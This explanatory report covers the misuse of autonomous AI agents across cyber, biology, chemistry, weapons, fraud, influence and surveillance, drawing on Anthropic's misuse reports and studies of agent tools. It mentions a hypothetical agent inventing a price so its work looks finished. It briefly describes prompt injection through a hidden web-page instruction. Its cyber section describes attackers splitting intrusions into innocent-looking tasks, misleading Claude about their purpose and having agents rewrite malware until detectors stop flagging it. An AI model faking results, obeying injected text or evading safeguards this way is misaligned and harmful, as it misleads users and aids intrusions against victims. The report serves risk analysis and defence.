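# Misuse of autonomous AI agents across domains: evidence, safeguards and what transfers from cybersecurity

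## What is a dual-use AI agent, and what counts as misusing one?

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps, choosing and carrying out actions through software tools. The same kind of model answers questions in chatbots such as ChatGPT, and it becomes an agent once it has tools and permission to use them without asking each time. Companies use agents to write software, research markets and handle routine paperwork. Many of these abilities are dual-use, meaning they can serve harmful ends as well as beneficial ones. For example, an agent that can test a company's network for weaknesses can also help an intruder get in. Misuse is a person's deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm.

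Researchers first used language models mainly to generate or interpret text inside larger programs. Early agents such as ReAct and Reflexion then put a model in a loop with planning, memory and tools. *From Language to Action* (Chowa, Alvi and colleagues, 2025) reviews 108 papers on this later work. Nobody has settled where a chatbot ends and an agent begins, but *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) sets a practical threshold for the 30 products it catalogues. A system had to work with little oversight, break a high-level objective into subgoals, change things in its environment (in practice, have write access to a computer) and handle vague instructions on new tasks. It also had to make at least three tool calls reliably on its own.

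### How an agent works

Suppose a small hotel needs 200 bath towels. In a single instruction, the manager asks an AI agent to find suppliers who can deliver within three weeks, compare their prices and draft an order to the best one.

The instruction goes first to the scaffolding, the code around a model that gives it tools, memory and a way to chain steps. The scaffolding passes the instruction to the model with a list of available tools: web search, a browser, a spreadsheet and the drafts folder of the hotel's email. The model can only produce text, so it writes a short plan followed by a request for a web search in a fixed format. The scaffolding recognises the format, runs the search, adds the results to the text and sends everything back to the model. Calling outside programs or services in this way is known as tool use.

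Two of the first five suppliers the model finds sell only to shops, so it requests the price lists of the other three. One supplier quotes by the dozen, and the model uses the spreadsheet to convert the figures. Another needs five weeks to deliver, so the model searches for a replacement. It does this without a programmer having written a rule for slow towel suppliers, which is the practical difference between an agent and an ordinary automated script. The transcript eventually grows too long for the model to process at once, so the scaffolding keeps a file of notes (the agent's memory) and gives the model the relevant lines. After thirty or so rounds of planning, acting and reading the result, the model writes the order. The manager corrects the delivery address and sends the order.

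How much the manager has to do varies by product. Staufer and colleagues use a five-level scale that runs from a user who directs every decision to a user who only watches. The hotel's agent, with its human sign-off at the end, is at about the fourth level. Ordinary chat assistants are mostly at the lower three levels. Agents that operate a web browser reach the top two, and users of two of the five browser agents in the Index could not easily intervene once a task had started. Staufer and colleagues also note that words like "choose" and "pursue" are shorthand for computation when applied to agents and don't imply human-like intention.

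The model is therefore only one part of the agent. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) points out that most security research still concentrates on the model alone. The parts often belong to different companies. OpenAI controls both the model and the scaffolding of its ChatGPT Agent, but HubSpot, which sells business software, builds its Breeze agents on OpenAI's models and lets customers configure them. HubSpot can't anticipate every use customers will find, and customers can't inspect the model. When someone misuses such an agent, each company may have only part of the information about what happened.

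### Two ways to split up a project

Task decomposition means splitting a goal into smaller tasks, which either the agent or the person directing it can do. The hotel's agent split "draft an order" into searching, comparing and writing. One transcript contained all three tasks and the instruction that stated their purpose, and the company running the model could in principle read all of it.

The manager could instead ask one chatbot for a list of towel makers, open a new session the next day to compare prices, and have another company's model write the email. People often split work this way for ordinary reasons, such as a free plan running out or a colleague preferring a different product. No provider then sees the whole project, and only the manager knows its purpose. Someone with a harmful aim can divide work among sessions, accounts or models in the same way, and we don't yet know how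 well safeguards can recognise the project from its parts.

The distinction is slightly less clear for teams of agents. Chowa and colleagues describe systems of several models that take specialised roles and pass work to one another. If a single scaffold coordinates the models, the system as a whole still does its own planning, though each model may receive only a fragment of the job.

### Dual use, misuse and uplift

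Dual use is a property of a capability, not of the person using it. In export control, the term covers goods with both civilian and military applications. Dual use is hard to design out of agents because generality is a large part of what customers pay for. An agent that can find vendors, compare offers and write convincing business emails would be about as useful to a fraudster as to a hotel. Some product features are even more problematic. Staufer and colleagues found that six of their 30 agents present themselves to websites in ways that mimic an ordinary person's browser. This helps a customer whose errand would fail on a site that blocks bots, but it would also help somebody running fake accounts.

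Misuse depends on what the person is trying to do, and the actions alone often fail to reveal it. A security tester and a criminal may probe the same server with the same tools, and the difference is that the server's owner hired one of them. It helps to keep misuse apart from other ways in which the towel order could go wrong:

- The agent confuses dozens with single towels and orders 2,400. This is an accident, and nobody wanted it.
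- The agent fails to open a price list and makes up a plausible price so that the comparison looks finished. If this reflects a tendency that training gave the model, against the wishes of developer and user alike, it is misaligned behaviour.
- A supplier hides text in its web page telling visiting agents to forward the hotel's customer list, and the agent does so. Here a third party has hijacked the agent.
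- The manager tells the agent to order in the name of another hotel and leave it with the bill. Only this is misuse in the sense defined above.

Hijacking is the easiest of these to confuse with misuse, because whoever supplies the malicious instructions means harm. But the account's owner is the victim, and banning the account would punish the wrong person. Hijacking also has a different cause. Xu and colleagues trace the technique, which security researchers call prompt injection, to the agent's failure to separate instructions from data, which leads it to follow commands in text it should only read. In 2025 security researchers reported weaknesses of this kind in Comet, the browser agent of the search company Perplexity.

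Uplift is how much more harm, speed or scale a person achieves with AI than with the other means available. An alarming transcript does not establish it, because it lacks that comparison. If the hotel's clerk, using a search engine and a telephone, takes two days to do a task that the agent does in an hour, the hotel has gained speed but no new ability. A newcomer who does not know how to buy wholesale would gain more, and a professional buyer perhaps nothing. Uplift also depends on which alternative researchers compare the agent with, such as a library, a search engine or a hired expert. Evidence that a criminal used an agent is therefore evidence of misuse, but it does not show how much uplift the agent provided.

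### Why carrying out the work matters

According to Staufer and colleagues, chatbots often cause harm when people act on what the model wrote, for instance by deploying malicious code, while an agent can cause harm directly, for instance by hacking a website.

This matters because people often lack the labour for a harmful project rather than the knowledge. Many such projects consist largely of tedious work, such as writing to hundreds of strangers or sorting through stolen files. Accomplices who could share that work cost money, and they may refuse or go to the police. An agent can supply some of the labour as well as the know-how, which could let one person attempt what used to take a group.

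This argument has two limits. First, an agent's labour is mostly digital, so it removes only the obstacles that consist of work at a computer. It can't mix chemicals or machine a metal part unless someone connects it to equipment that can. Second, when an agent does the work on the developer's servers, the developer may have a record of every step, whereas when a chatbot explains something and the user carries it out at home, the developer sees only a question and an answer. The developer has no such record if the user runs a downloaded model on a private machine.

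### The basic safeguards

Developers use several measures against misuse. Refusal training trains the model itself to decline prohibited requests, so its effectiveness is limited by how well the model can infer what is going on from the conversation. A safety classifier is a separate model that reads requests or outputs and flags or blocks prohibited content. Monitoring is the search for signs of abuse across a service, often after the fact and with human investigators. Stateful monitoring evaluates a series of requests together instead of each alone.

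Other measures apply to people. Under trusted access, a company gives restricted capabilities only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked. Account bans cut off users caught misusing the service, although a banned user may return under another name or go to a competitor.

Many of the controls that agent products advertise are meant to protect the user from accidents and hijacking. Coding agents ask for confirmation before they edit files or run commands, and some browser agents pause before a payment. Twenty of the 30 agents in the Index have a documented way to pause or stop them. These controls do very little against misuse, because the user who approves the agent's actions is the one who intends the harm.

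Outsiders also have little evidence for judging how well the safeguards work. At the end of 2025, Staufer and colleagues found no published internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information about outside testing for 23. Only four had safety documentation written for the agent rather than for the underlying model. This matters because safety-critical behaviour comes from an agent's planning, tools and memory as well as its model, as Staufer said in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*.

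### How capable and widespread agents are in late 2026

The best-known measure of what agents can do comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group pays skilled people to complete software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which that predicted chance is 50%. It measures task difficulty, not how long the agent runs, since agents usually finish several times faster than people. An agent's success rate can also vary widely among tasks of similar length. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of mid-2025, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks near that length, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time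 on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

By May 2026 the best models had become too capable for the test, and METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. On November 20 it published a harder set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The week is a rough figure because most of the human completion times in the new set are estimates.

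Models do less well at work that calls for judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs good enough to use, but the newest models are getting close. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, where models a year earlier fell clearly below it.

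The writer and investor Ramez Naam thinks the headline numbers are misleading. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work. By Faisal's account of the analysis, agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, while extrapolations from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times longer. Both sets of figures can be right, because METR's older tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while METR itself says that real jobs are messier and depend on context that a newcomer lacks.

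*The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports that active users of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other office work, increased more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. Each week, more than a tenth of users ran three or more agents at once at some point. In August the head of Codex confirmed 20 million weekly users, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu (*OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓*, 2026). These figures come from OpenAI, which sells Codex, and Constantin raises this caution about the Codex study in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents* (2026). Even so, the figures show that harmful users, however many there are, are hidden among a very large number of other users.

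The difference between work that can be checked and work that needs judgement probably matters more for misuse than any single time horizon. An agent that fails half the time is still useful to someone who can retry easily and see at once whether an attempt worked. Attempts to break into a computer often give such immediate feedback, whereas a laboratory experiment can take days to show that it has failed and may not show why.

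## Which domains face comparable risks?

Hacking a server and making a toxin differ in several ways, including how soon an attempt shows whether it worked. Six questions help identify which kinds of misuse are alike. How much of the work is digital? Does the agent get quick feedback? What materials and skills does the project still need, even with the agent's help? Can anyone tell harmful requests from harmless ones? How severe is the harm, and can anyone undo it? Can defenders fix the weakness that made the harm possible?

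### Six tests of comparability

An agent can do more of the work in a cyberattack than in any other harmful project. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) points out that cyberattacks can take place entirely in the digital domain, in theory without any human involvement, unlike chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Most other harmful projects involve both digital and physical work. A guided missile, for example, needs physical hardware as well as guidance software.

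In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (January 2026), Heelan set out two conditions under which more computing power can replace more hackers. The agent needs an environment where it can search for solutions without human help, and a fast, accurate way to check them. Writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) meets both conditions. Heelan was less sure about work inside a live network, where one wrong action can expose the intruder and end the attempt. That doubt now looks weaker for hacking, because eight months later Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described a data theft in which agents did nearly all of the work. The doubt still applies to projects where each failure means losing weeks or a piece of hardware.

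Needing physical materials or facilities slows attackers down and gives other people a chance to notice them. Cyberattacks require no goods that a government could easily regulate, according to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), whereas a new biological weapon requires access to a laboratory and a radiological one requires radioactive material. According to an article in Lawfare, biological weapons also require DNA synthesis services and a means of delivery, but these barriers are far lower than they used to be.

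Skills are a less dependable barrier than materials. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review, finds that models can now supply some tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people usually get only from hands-on laboratory work. Experts still disagree about whether this mainly helps novices or mainly makes skilled people faster. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) argues that published research most helps people who can apply a piece of knowledge but couldn't have discovered it. Something similar probably holds for agents, but an agent can also do some of the applying, which would extend the benefit to less skilled people.

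Safeguards that block requests work only if a person or classifier can tell which requests are harmful. The wording of a request sometimes reveals a harmful project, but often it doesn't. Anthropic concluded that it could not reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical areas of biology. It had a similar problem with a buyer of military goods, whose supplier searches and requests for quotes looked "individually mundane". In a dating scam, each exchange looked like ordinary roleplay, and only someone who knew how the whole business worked could see the deception.

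Severity is hard to compare across domains because it has no common unit. Even within hacking, the harm depends on the target. Harms of the same size can also differ in how reversible they are. A company can restore deleted files from a backup, but it can't get stolen ones back. Banks can sometimes reverse a transfer, but cryptocurrency payments are usually final.

The last test, repair, comes from Shevlane and Dafoe's work on when publishing dangerous research helps defenders more than attackers. In their framework, a good defence must exist and be easy to distribute. Programmers can often write a software patch within weeks and send it out as an automatic update. Door locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the lock system, building by building. Some viruses have no vaccine,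 and there is no adequate protection against a nuclear bomb. Social weaknesses can be the hardest to repair. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone, exploiting the way people recognise each other by voice, which nobody would want to change.

AI has made the software case less reassuring than it was in 2020. An October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which one AI system found 77% of the flaws planted in 54 million lines of code and patched 61%. This helps defenders, but attackers have also become faster, and the time available to fix a flaw after its disclosure has shrunk to days in some cases. Unlike attackers, defenders in critical sectors also have to establish that an AI tool is reliable before they use it.

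### Seven domains side by side

The table applies the tests to seven domains. The entries are judgements about the usual case, and individual projects can differ a lot.

| Domain | How much is digital? | Quick feedback? | Materials and skills still needed | Can anyone tell harmful from harmless? | Severity and reversibility | Can defenders repair the weakness? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Nearly all, since the target is a computer | Yes: an exploit works or it doesn't | Few: computing power and a connection | With difficulty: hired testers do the same things | Depends on the target; systems recover, stolen data stays stolen | Usually: vendors can send out patches, if users install them in time |
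| Biology | Part: design and planning, but not laboratory work | No: experiments are slow and fail for unclear reasons | Many: laboratory, DNA, hands-on skill, means of delivery | Rarely: vaccine research raises the same questions | Potentially the worst, because a pathogen can spread; irreversible | Slowly: vaccines take time and some viruses have none |
| Chemistry | Part: design and planning, but not synthesis | No: somebody has to make and test the substance | Many: regulated ingredients, equipment, safe handling | With difficulty: software that lowers a molecule's toxicity can also raise it | High but more local, since chemicals don't reproduce; irreversible | Partly: protective gear and treatment help, but people remain vulnerable |
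| Conventional weapons | Part: software and purchasing, but not manufacture | Mixed: simulations are quick, field tests are not | Many: hardware, explosives, engineers, a test site | Sometimes: a missile design is obvious, a parts order is not | High, within the weapon's reach; irreversible | Poorly: an attack can come from many directions |
| Fraud | Nearly all: contact and payment both happen online | Yes: the victim pays, replies or goes quiet | Few: accounts, a way to receive money, sometimes real people for video calls | With difficulty: a scam message can read like normal conversation | Mostly lost money; banks can reverse some payments | Partly: banks can add checks, but people still need to trust each other |
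| Influence operations | Mostly: writing and posting, though broadcasters still matter | Mixed: clicks come at once, changes of belief are hard to see | An audience, which is scarcer than text | With difficulty: lawful campaigners write similar material | Diffuse and hard to measure; corrections may miss the original readers | Poorly: platforms can remove accounts but can't restore trust |
| Surveillance | Mostly: analysis is digital, collection may need network access | Mixed: broken software is obvious, a wrong identification may not be | Access to data, which states often have already | With difficulty: market researchers also sort people by place and opinion | Severe for those identified, who may face prison; exposure is permanent | Poorly: people can't change their faces or families |

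Fraud is the domain most like hacking. Both are almost wholly digital, and in both an attacker quickly learns whether an attempt worked. But a bank can't correct its customers' judgement the way a software company can patch a flaw.

Influence operations look less comparable on closer inspection, because the writing is easy to automate but probably wasn't the main obstacle. In one experiment with 8,221 people, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI-written propaganda raised agreement by about 21 percentage points, compared with 23 for real covert propaganda written by humans. However, getting content in front of people often costs more than producing it, and AI-generated items make up only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media. Similarly, most of the material Anthropic traced drew little or no genuine engagement, and it reached the most people where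 state media carried it.

An AI agent can do less of the work in a biological attack than in hacking and has to wait longer to learn whether it succeeded, but the worst outcome is far worse and defenders can't count on repairing the damage afterwards. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, a commentary, reports that a RAND Corporation study by Casey Aveggio and colleagues concluded in August 2025 that biology currently favours the attacker. Chemical attacks involve most of the same obstacles, but chemical agents aren't contagious.

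Weapons development resembles hacking in its software work and chemistry in its hardware work. In the weapons software cases that Anthropic investigated, the people involved already had the hardware and expertise, and they used Claude, Anthropic's model, for programming and paperwork. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) found that models could do some military and intelligence tasks that only a small number of highly trained experts could do before. It therefore makes more sense to compare tasks than whole domains, since writing guidance code may have more in common with writing an exploit than with casting a rocket motor.

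### What a count of agents' tools can show

The tools available to agents give a rough picture of what agents could do across all domains. For *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) collected 177,436 tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein works at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks, and at the University of Oxford. The tools all use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to outside software, in which a small program called a server offers an agent one or more tools. The hotel's agent could have got its browser and spreadsheet this way.

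Stein searched GitHub, where programmers share code, and a registry of servers called Smithery, and found 73,338 candidates. Stein removed duplicates and GitHub projects that no user had starred, then had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, remove entries that weren't real servers, which left 19,388. The same model sorted the servers' tools into three types. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending an email. As a check, fourteen people with master's degrees or doctorates in machine learning each labelled 100 tools, and they agreed with the model 81% of the time.

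Action tools made up 36% of the tools published, but their share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months. Much of the growth came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. Software development and other IT work accounted for 67% of the tools and about 90% of server downloads, so the figures for other domains are based on much less data.

Stein argues that risk increases as tools move along five attributes:

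- From reading or analysing to acting.
- From narrow settings, such as one company's database, to open ones, such as the web.
- From low-stakes to high-stakes work. Stein estimated the stakes from a US survey that asks workers how much their decisions affect other people, money and reputations.
- From small-scale use to use across many kinds of work and many countries.
- From human to AI authorship. The share of new servers with signs of AI help in their first month rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026.

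These attributes are relevant to accidents and misaligned behaviour as well as misuse. The move to open settings is probably the most difficult for safeguards to handle. A tool that only transfers cryptocurrency has an obvious purpose and risks, but a browser tool can fetch a price list or malware. General-purpose tools grew from 41% to 50% of downloads, and as they spread, it becomes harder to tell from a tool's name what its user is doing.

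Stein measured exposure, not misuse. Exposure here means the range of things agents could do if someone told them to do harm. A browser tool adds one to the count whether a hotel uses it to find towels or someone uses it to set up a fake shop. Stein writes that a large action space (the set of things an agent can do) is not in itself harm.

Downloads are a rough measure even of use. Stein could match only 3,854 servers to download records, which show that someone installed a server but not whether an agent ever called its tools. A developer who sets up a new virtual machine every morning may generate a download each time, while someone who uses a remotely hosted server generates none. The count can also miss the most serious cases, because people with harmful aims can build private tools, as a Russian espionage group in Anthropic's report did. Misuse could therefore rise without an increase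 in public downloads, and a rapid increase in downloads wouldn't necessarily mean that misuse was common.

### What Anthropic found and how it chose its cases

Anthropic has published the broadest public collection of evidence of actual misuse. Its report, released on September 10, 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and illicit distillation. The table omits distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, because the main victim here is the AI company itself.

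Anthropic therefore reported cases in every domain in the table except chemistry, which it does not list separately. Two cases relevant to chemistry, about venoms and toxins, appear under biology. Anthropic described the people in the biology cases as working scientists and did not assert that they intended harm, so these are cases of possible misuse. A thousand fake accounts built to manipulate an election are much clearer evidence of misuse.

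These cases cannot show how common misuse is. Anthropic chose them because they were the most notable and novel it had found, and it says that they "aren't typical misuse". Having six weapons cases and five biology cases doesn't mean that weapons misuse is more common than biological misuse. Estimating a rate would require the number of users or projects in each domain and some idea of how many harmful ones went unnoticed. Anthropic came closest to this when it searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science, but the search covered only a group that Anthropic already had reason to watch.

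Detection also distorts the evidence, because Anthropic sees only what passes through its own models and is more likely to catch projects that look suspicious. Where harmful requests resemble harmless ones, a short list of cases could mean that misuse is rare or that it is hard to spot. Apart from one distillation case, all the activity involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not its more powerful Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic attributes this partly to its safeguards, but it also means that the cases provide little evidence of how much the strongest models would help someone who got past those safeguards.

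### Where the public record is thin

Of the domains in the table, chemistry has the weakest evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that evaluations of chemical risk have received less attention than evaluations of biological risk. In both fields, researchers who study weapons too directly may break national security laws or treaties, so they often test harmless substitute tasks, such as making a medicine. Developers sometimes withhold the results, and much of the relevant government data is classified.

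Secrecy is presumably even tighter for nuclear weapons, so a lack of public cases could reflect either a lack of attempts or governments' silence about them. Anthropic has worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration on ways to evaluate and reduce nuclear risks from AI. Such work shows that officials take the possibility seriously, but not that anyone has tried it. The need for nuclear material is a large obstacle that no agent can remove, but if someone did get past it, defenders would have almost nothing to repair.

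Financial market manipulation has the opposite problem, because the activity is digital and the tools are easy to find. Stein counted 47 servers that could make payments in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026. Finance also had more tools for high-stakes work than the general pattern would predict. But the dangers Stein discusses are mostly accidents of scale, such as many agents withdrawing money from a bank at once, and Stein calls these structural risks mostly theoretical. The growth in payment tools does not show whether anyone has used agents to rig a market. On the tests above, manipulation would probably resemble fraud, with quick feedback from prices and few physical requirements, though it could harm people who never dealt with the manipulator.

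For robots, there are tests of ability but few documented cases of misuse. Anthropic's *project pilot* describes Drone-Bench, which Anthropic developed with Andon Labs to test whether models can fly a drone to find and follow a target, as in aerial surveillance. Progress in robotics would also affect other rows of the table, because an agent that could handle laboratory glassware or assemble parts would weaken the physical barriers that now limit misuse in biology, chemistry and weapons but not in hacking.

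## How much of a cyberattack do agents carry out?

In the best-documented attacks since 2025, AI agents did most of the hands-on work, while people chose the victims, built the software that ran the agents (scaffolding) and decided what to do with the stolen data. Intruders usually work in stages. They study the target's systems for weaknesses (reconnaissance), use one to get in, move from the first computer to others on the same network (lateral movement) and copy the data they want. Then they sell it, demand money for it or hand it to a government. An agent can help at any stage, with anything from explaining an error message to running the whole stage unattended.

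Investigations of particular attacks show what real attackers did, but the investigators decide which cases to publish. A larger study of banned accounts provides the same kind of evidence on a wider scale. Tests on simulated networks are much better for measuring agents' ability because the conditions are known and the attempts are repeated, but they can't show how criminals use that ability.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

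In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an operation that used Claude Code, its coding agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The company believes this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack to run mostly without human intervention. It confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions.

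The group's scaffolding divided each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to several Claude agents. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and the operators misled Claude about the purpose of the work. The scaffolding tracked progress, combined the results and started the next stage. Most of the hacking tools were ordinary open-source programs that security testers use, so the group's main contribution was connecting them to the agents.

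Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity. At the peak, the agents made thousands of requests, often several per second, which is too fast for a person typing instructions. That speed is good evidence that software was running much of the attack, but it isn't enough to calculate a percentage, and Anthropic did not publish its calculation.

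The percentage also depends on what one counts. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next step. The person did about 4% of the work by time but made all the decisions to go ahead. An estimate of tactical work presumably also leaves out the effort of building the scaffolding before the attack.

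People chose the targets, approved the move from reconnaissance to breaking in, authorised the use of stolen credentials to go deeper into a network, and made the final decision about which data to take. Within those limits, the agents mapped the victims' systems, tested credentials, searched databases and sorted the stolen files by their value to an intelligence service.

The agents also made a lot of mistakes. Claude reported credentials that didn't work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic described these errors as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

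Some outside experts doubted the account. Anthropic's report contained no technical indicators, such as the attackers' server addresses, that other defenders could have used to check the account or look for the same group. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont said the attackers had not invented anything new.

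Beaumont's point fits Anthropic's account, which also describes ordinary tools. Tentler's point is harder to answer without the underlying records, but a group that attacks 30 targets at once can tolerate an unreliable agent. The campaign is therefore fairly strong evidence that a state-backed group delegated large parts of an attack to agents. The 80 to 90% figure is much weaker evidence, and nobody outside Anthropic has been able to reproduce it.

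### How the 2026 cases differ

By September 2026, Anthropic had found the same way of working in every type of attacker it investigated, from state intelligence services to individuals. Publicly available attack frameworks now provide much of the scaffolding that the espionage group had to build for itself.

In one of the new cases, a Russian-speaking operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic links the operation to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The operators set agents to check whether security products had detected their malware. If so, the agents rewrote the malware and tested it again until nothing flagged it.

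A new detection used to force attackers to spend time rebuilding their tools. When agents do the rebuilding, much of that burden shifts to defenders, who have to keep writing new detections. Anthropic says that capable attackers can now outpace defenders in this way "at least in theory".

The people in the Russian-linked operation stepped in mainly to refine the agents' standing instructions, but they still made each targeting decision when agents ran commands inside victims' networks. They stole data that included mailboxes from at least two drone component makers and more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.

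The extortion cases involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. One of them broke into an online software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In about 34 hours, it then collected sign-in tokens from more than 40 organisations, which can let an intruder into an account without a password. Agents did nearly all of this. In another break-in, the intruders went from one stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

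These operators often gave an agent a general goal, such as retrieving data from a set of targets, and left the details to it. Many may not have understood the systems they were stealing data from. A decade ago, an intruder who knew so little would probably have got stuck soon after getting in.

Individuals could also run operations that look like the work of a group. In spring 2026, a French-speaking political activist used Claude against European parties, media organisations, think tanks and their software suppliers. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the activist had gained internal access to at least 14. The activist then built a search engine that let anyone search by name for people affiliated with the targeted political movement. It combined newly stolen records with tens of millions of rows from older breaches.

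The agents' autonomy varied widely across the cases. Some attackers used Claude as an assistant for writing malware. Others directed it to run commands in a victim's network while a person picked each target. In the most autonomous cases, groups of agents attacked several victims in parallel for hours or days with little supervision, and some data collection ran on a schedule with no human involvement.

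People generally still decided whom to attack, whether the results were good enough, and how to make money from them. Attackers might not hand these decisions over even if agents could make them well. Choosing a victim may take a few minutes and depends on what the attacker wants, so automating it would save little labour.

More autonomy doesn't necessarily mean more harm. According to Anthropic, people directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins it reported. Autonomy lets an attacker work faster and take on more victims, including organisations that previously weren't worth the effort. But the damage to each victim still depends mostly on what that victim has to lose.

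Anthropic also judges that several of these campaigns would have required teams of skilled operators a year earlier. This claim about uplift is plausible given how many victims individual operators handled, but Anthropic did not compare the attackers with similar people working without AI. The attacks relied on familiar methods, namely stolen credentials, unpatched equipment and deceptive emails, although a few exploited previously unknown flaws in particular products.

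### A study of 832 banned accounts

A handful of notable cases can't show what most attackers do with AI. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined a larger group, 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The three researchers, who all work at Anthropic, included only a subset of the accounts banned in that period because they needed cases with enough detail to classify.

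For each account, the researchers summarized what the user had done and matched the actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods that security teams use to describe attacks in the same terms. The catalogue, maintained by the US nonprofit MITRE, groups methods, called techniques, under the goals they serve, called tactics, such as getting into a network. The researchers recorded 13,873 actions, which covered 482 techniques and all 14 tactics.

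Most of the activity was preparation. About two thirds of the banned accounts (560) used Claude to develop malware. Only 54, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement, which requires acting inside a network the attacker has already entered. So the autonomous operations in Anthropic's case reports were far from typical, at least until March 2026.

Those 54 accounts had an average risk score of 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Guru and colleagues found no other technique so strongly linked to high-risk accounts. This link may partly result from how the score is calculated, because their method scores techniques as well as accounts and gives especially high weight to activities such as lateral movement.

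### Why the score adds instead of multiplying

A traditional cybersecurity formula defines risk as threat × vulnerability × impact, so the risk is zero if any factor is zero. This makes sense when estimating whether a particular attack will do damage, since a determined attacker can't get into a system with no weakness, and a break-in that affects nothing of value does no harm.

Guru and colleagues wanted to know which users deserve attention, including those who haven't harmed anybody yet. Their score is the sum of three components: the user's threat profile, how much the model contributed to the harmful request, and the observed or potential impact. The example below applies both kinds of arithmetic to the same invented component scores, each from 0 to 10.

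| Invented account | Threat | Model's contribution | Impact | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: made working malware, no known victim | 8 | 9 | 0 | 17 | 0 |
| B: moderate on every component | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 125 |
| C: determined, but got little useful help | 9 | 1 | 5 | 15 | 45 |

Multiplication ranks account A last because it has no known victim. Addition ranks it first, which is more useful to a company that wants to stop people before they attack. But addition also ties account C with B, even though the model barely helped C, so a high total doesn't necessarily mean that AI provided much uplift.

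Addition can also give a high score to someone who meant no harm. Guru and colleagues give the example of an inexperienced user who experiments with a coding agent and accidentally produces an exploit that can spread by itself. Anthropic would still want to know about this, even though it isn't misuse. Guru and colleagues accept that their scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed. The scores measure how concerning a case is, which depends partly on what Anthropic decided to be concerned about.

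### Did attackers become more dangerous or easier to catch?

The share of accounts with a risk score of medium or higher rose from about 33% in the first half of the study to about 56% in the second half. Guru and colleagues interpret this as a sign that AI is making sophisticated attacks easier to carry out, but they acknowledge that improved detection may have contributed to the increase.

After the espionage campaign, Anthropic improved its classifiers for cyber misuse and began developing ways to detect autonomous attacks earlier. The campaign came to light around the middle of the study period, so these improvements would mainly have affected the second half. If Anthropic got better at finding the most dangerous users in particular, those users' share of the banned accounts would have risen even if attackers hadn't changed.

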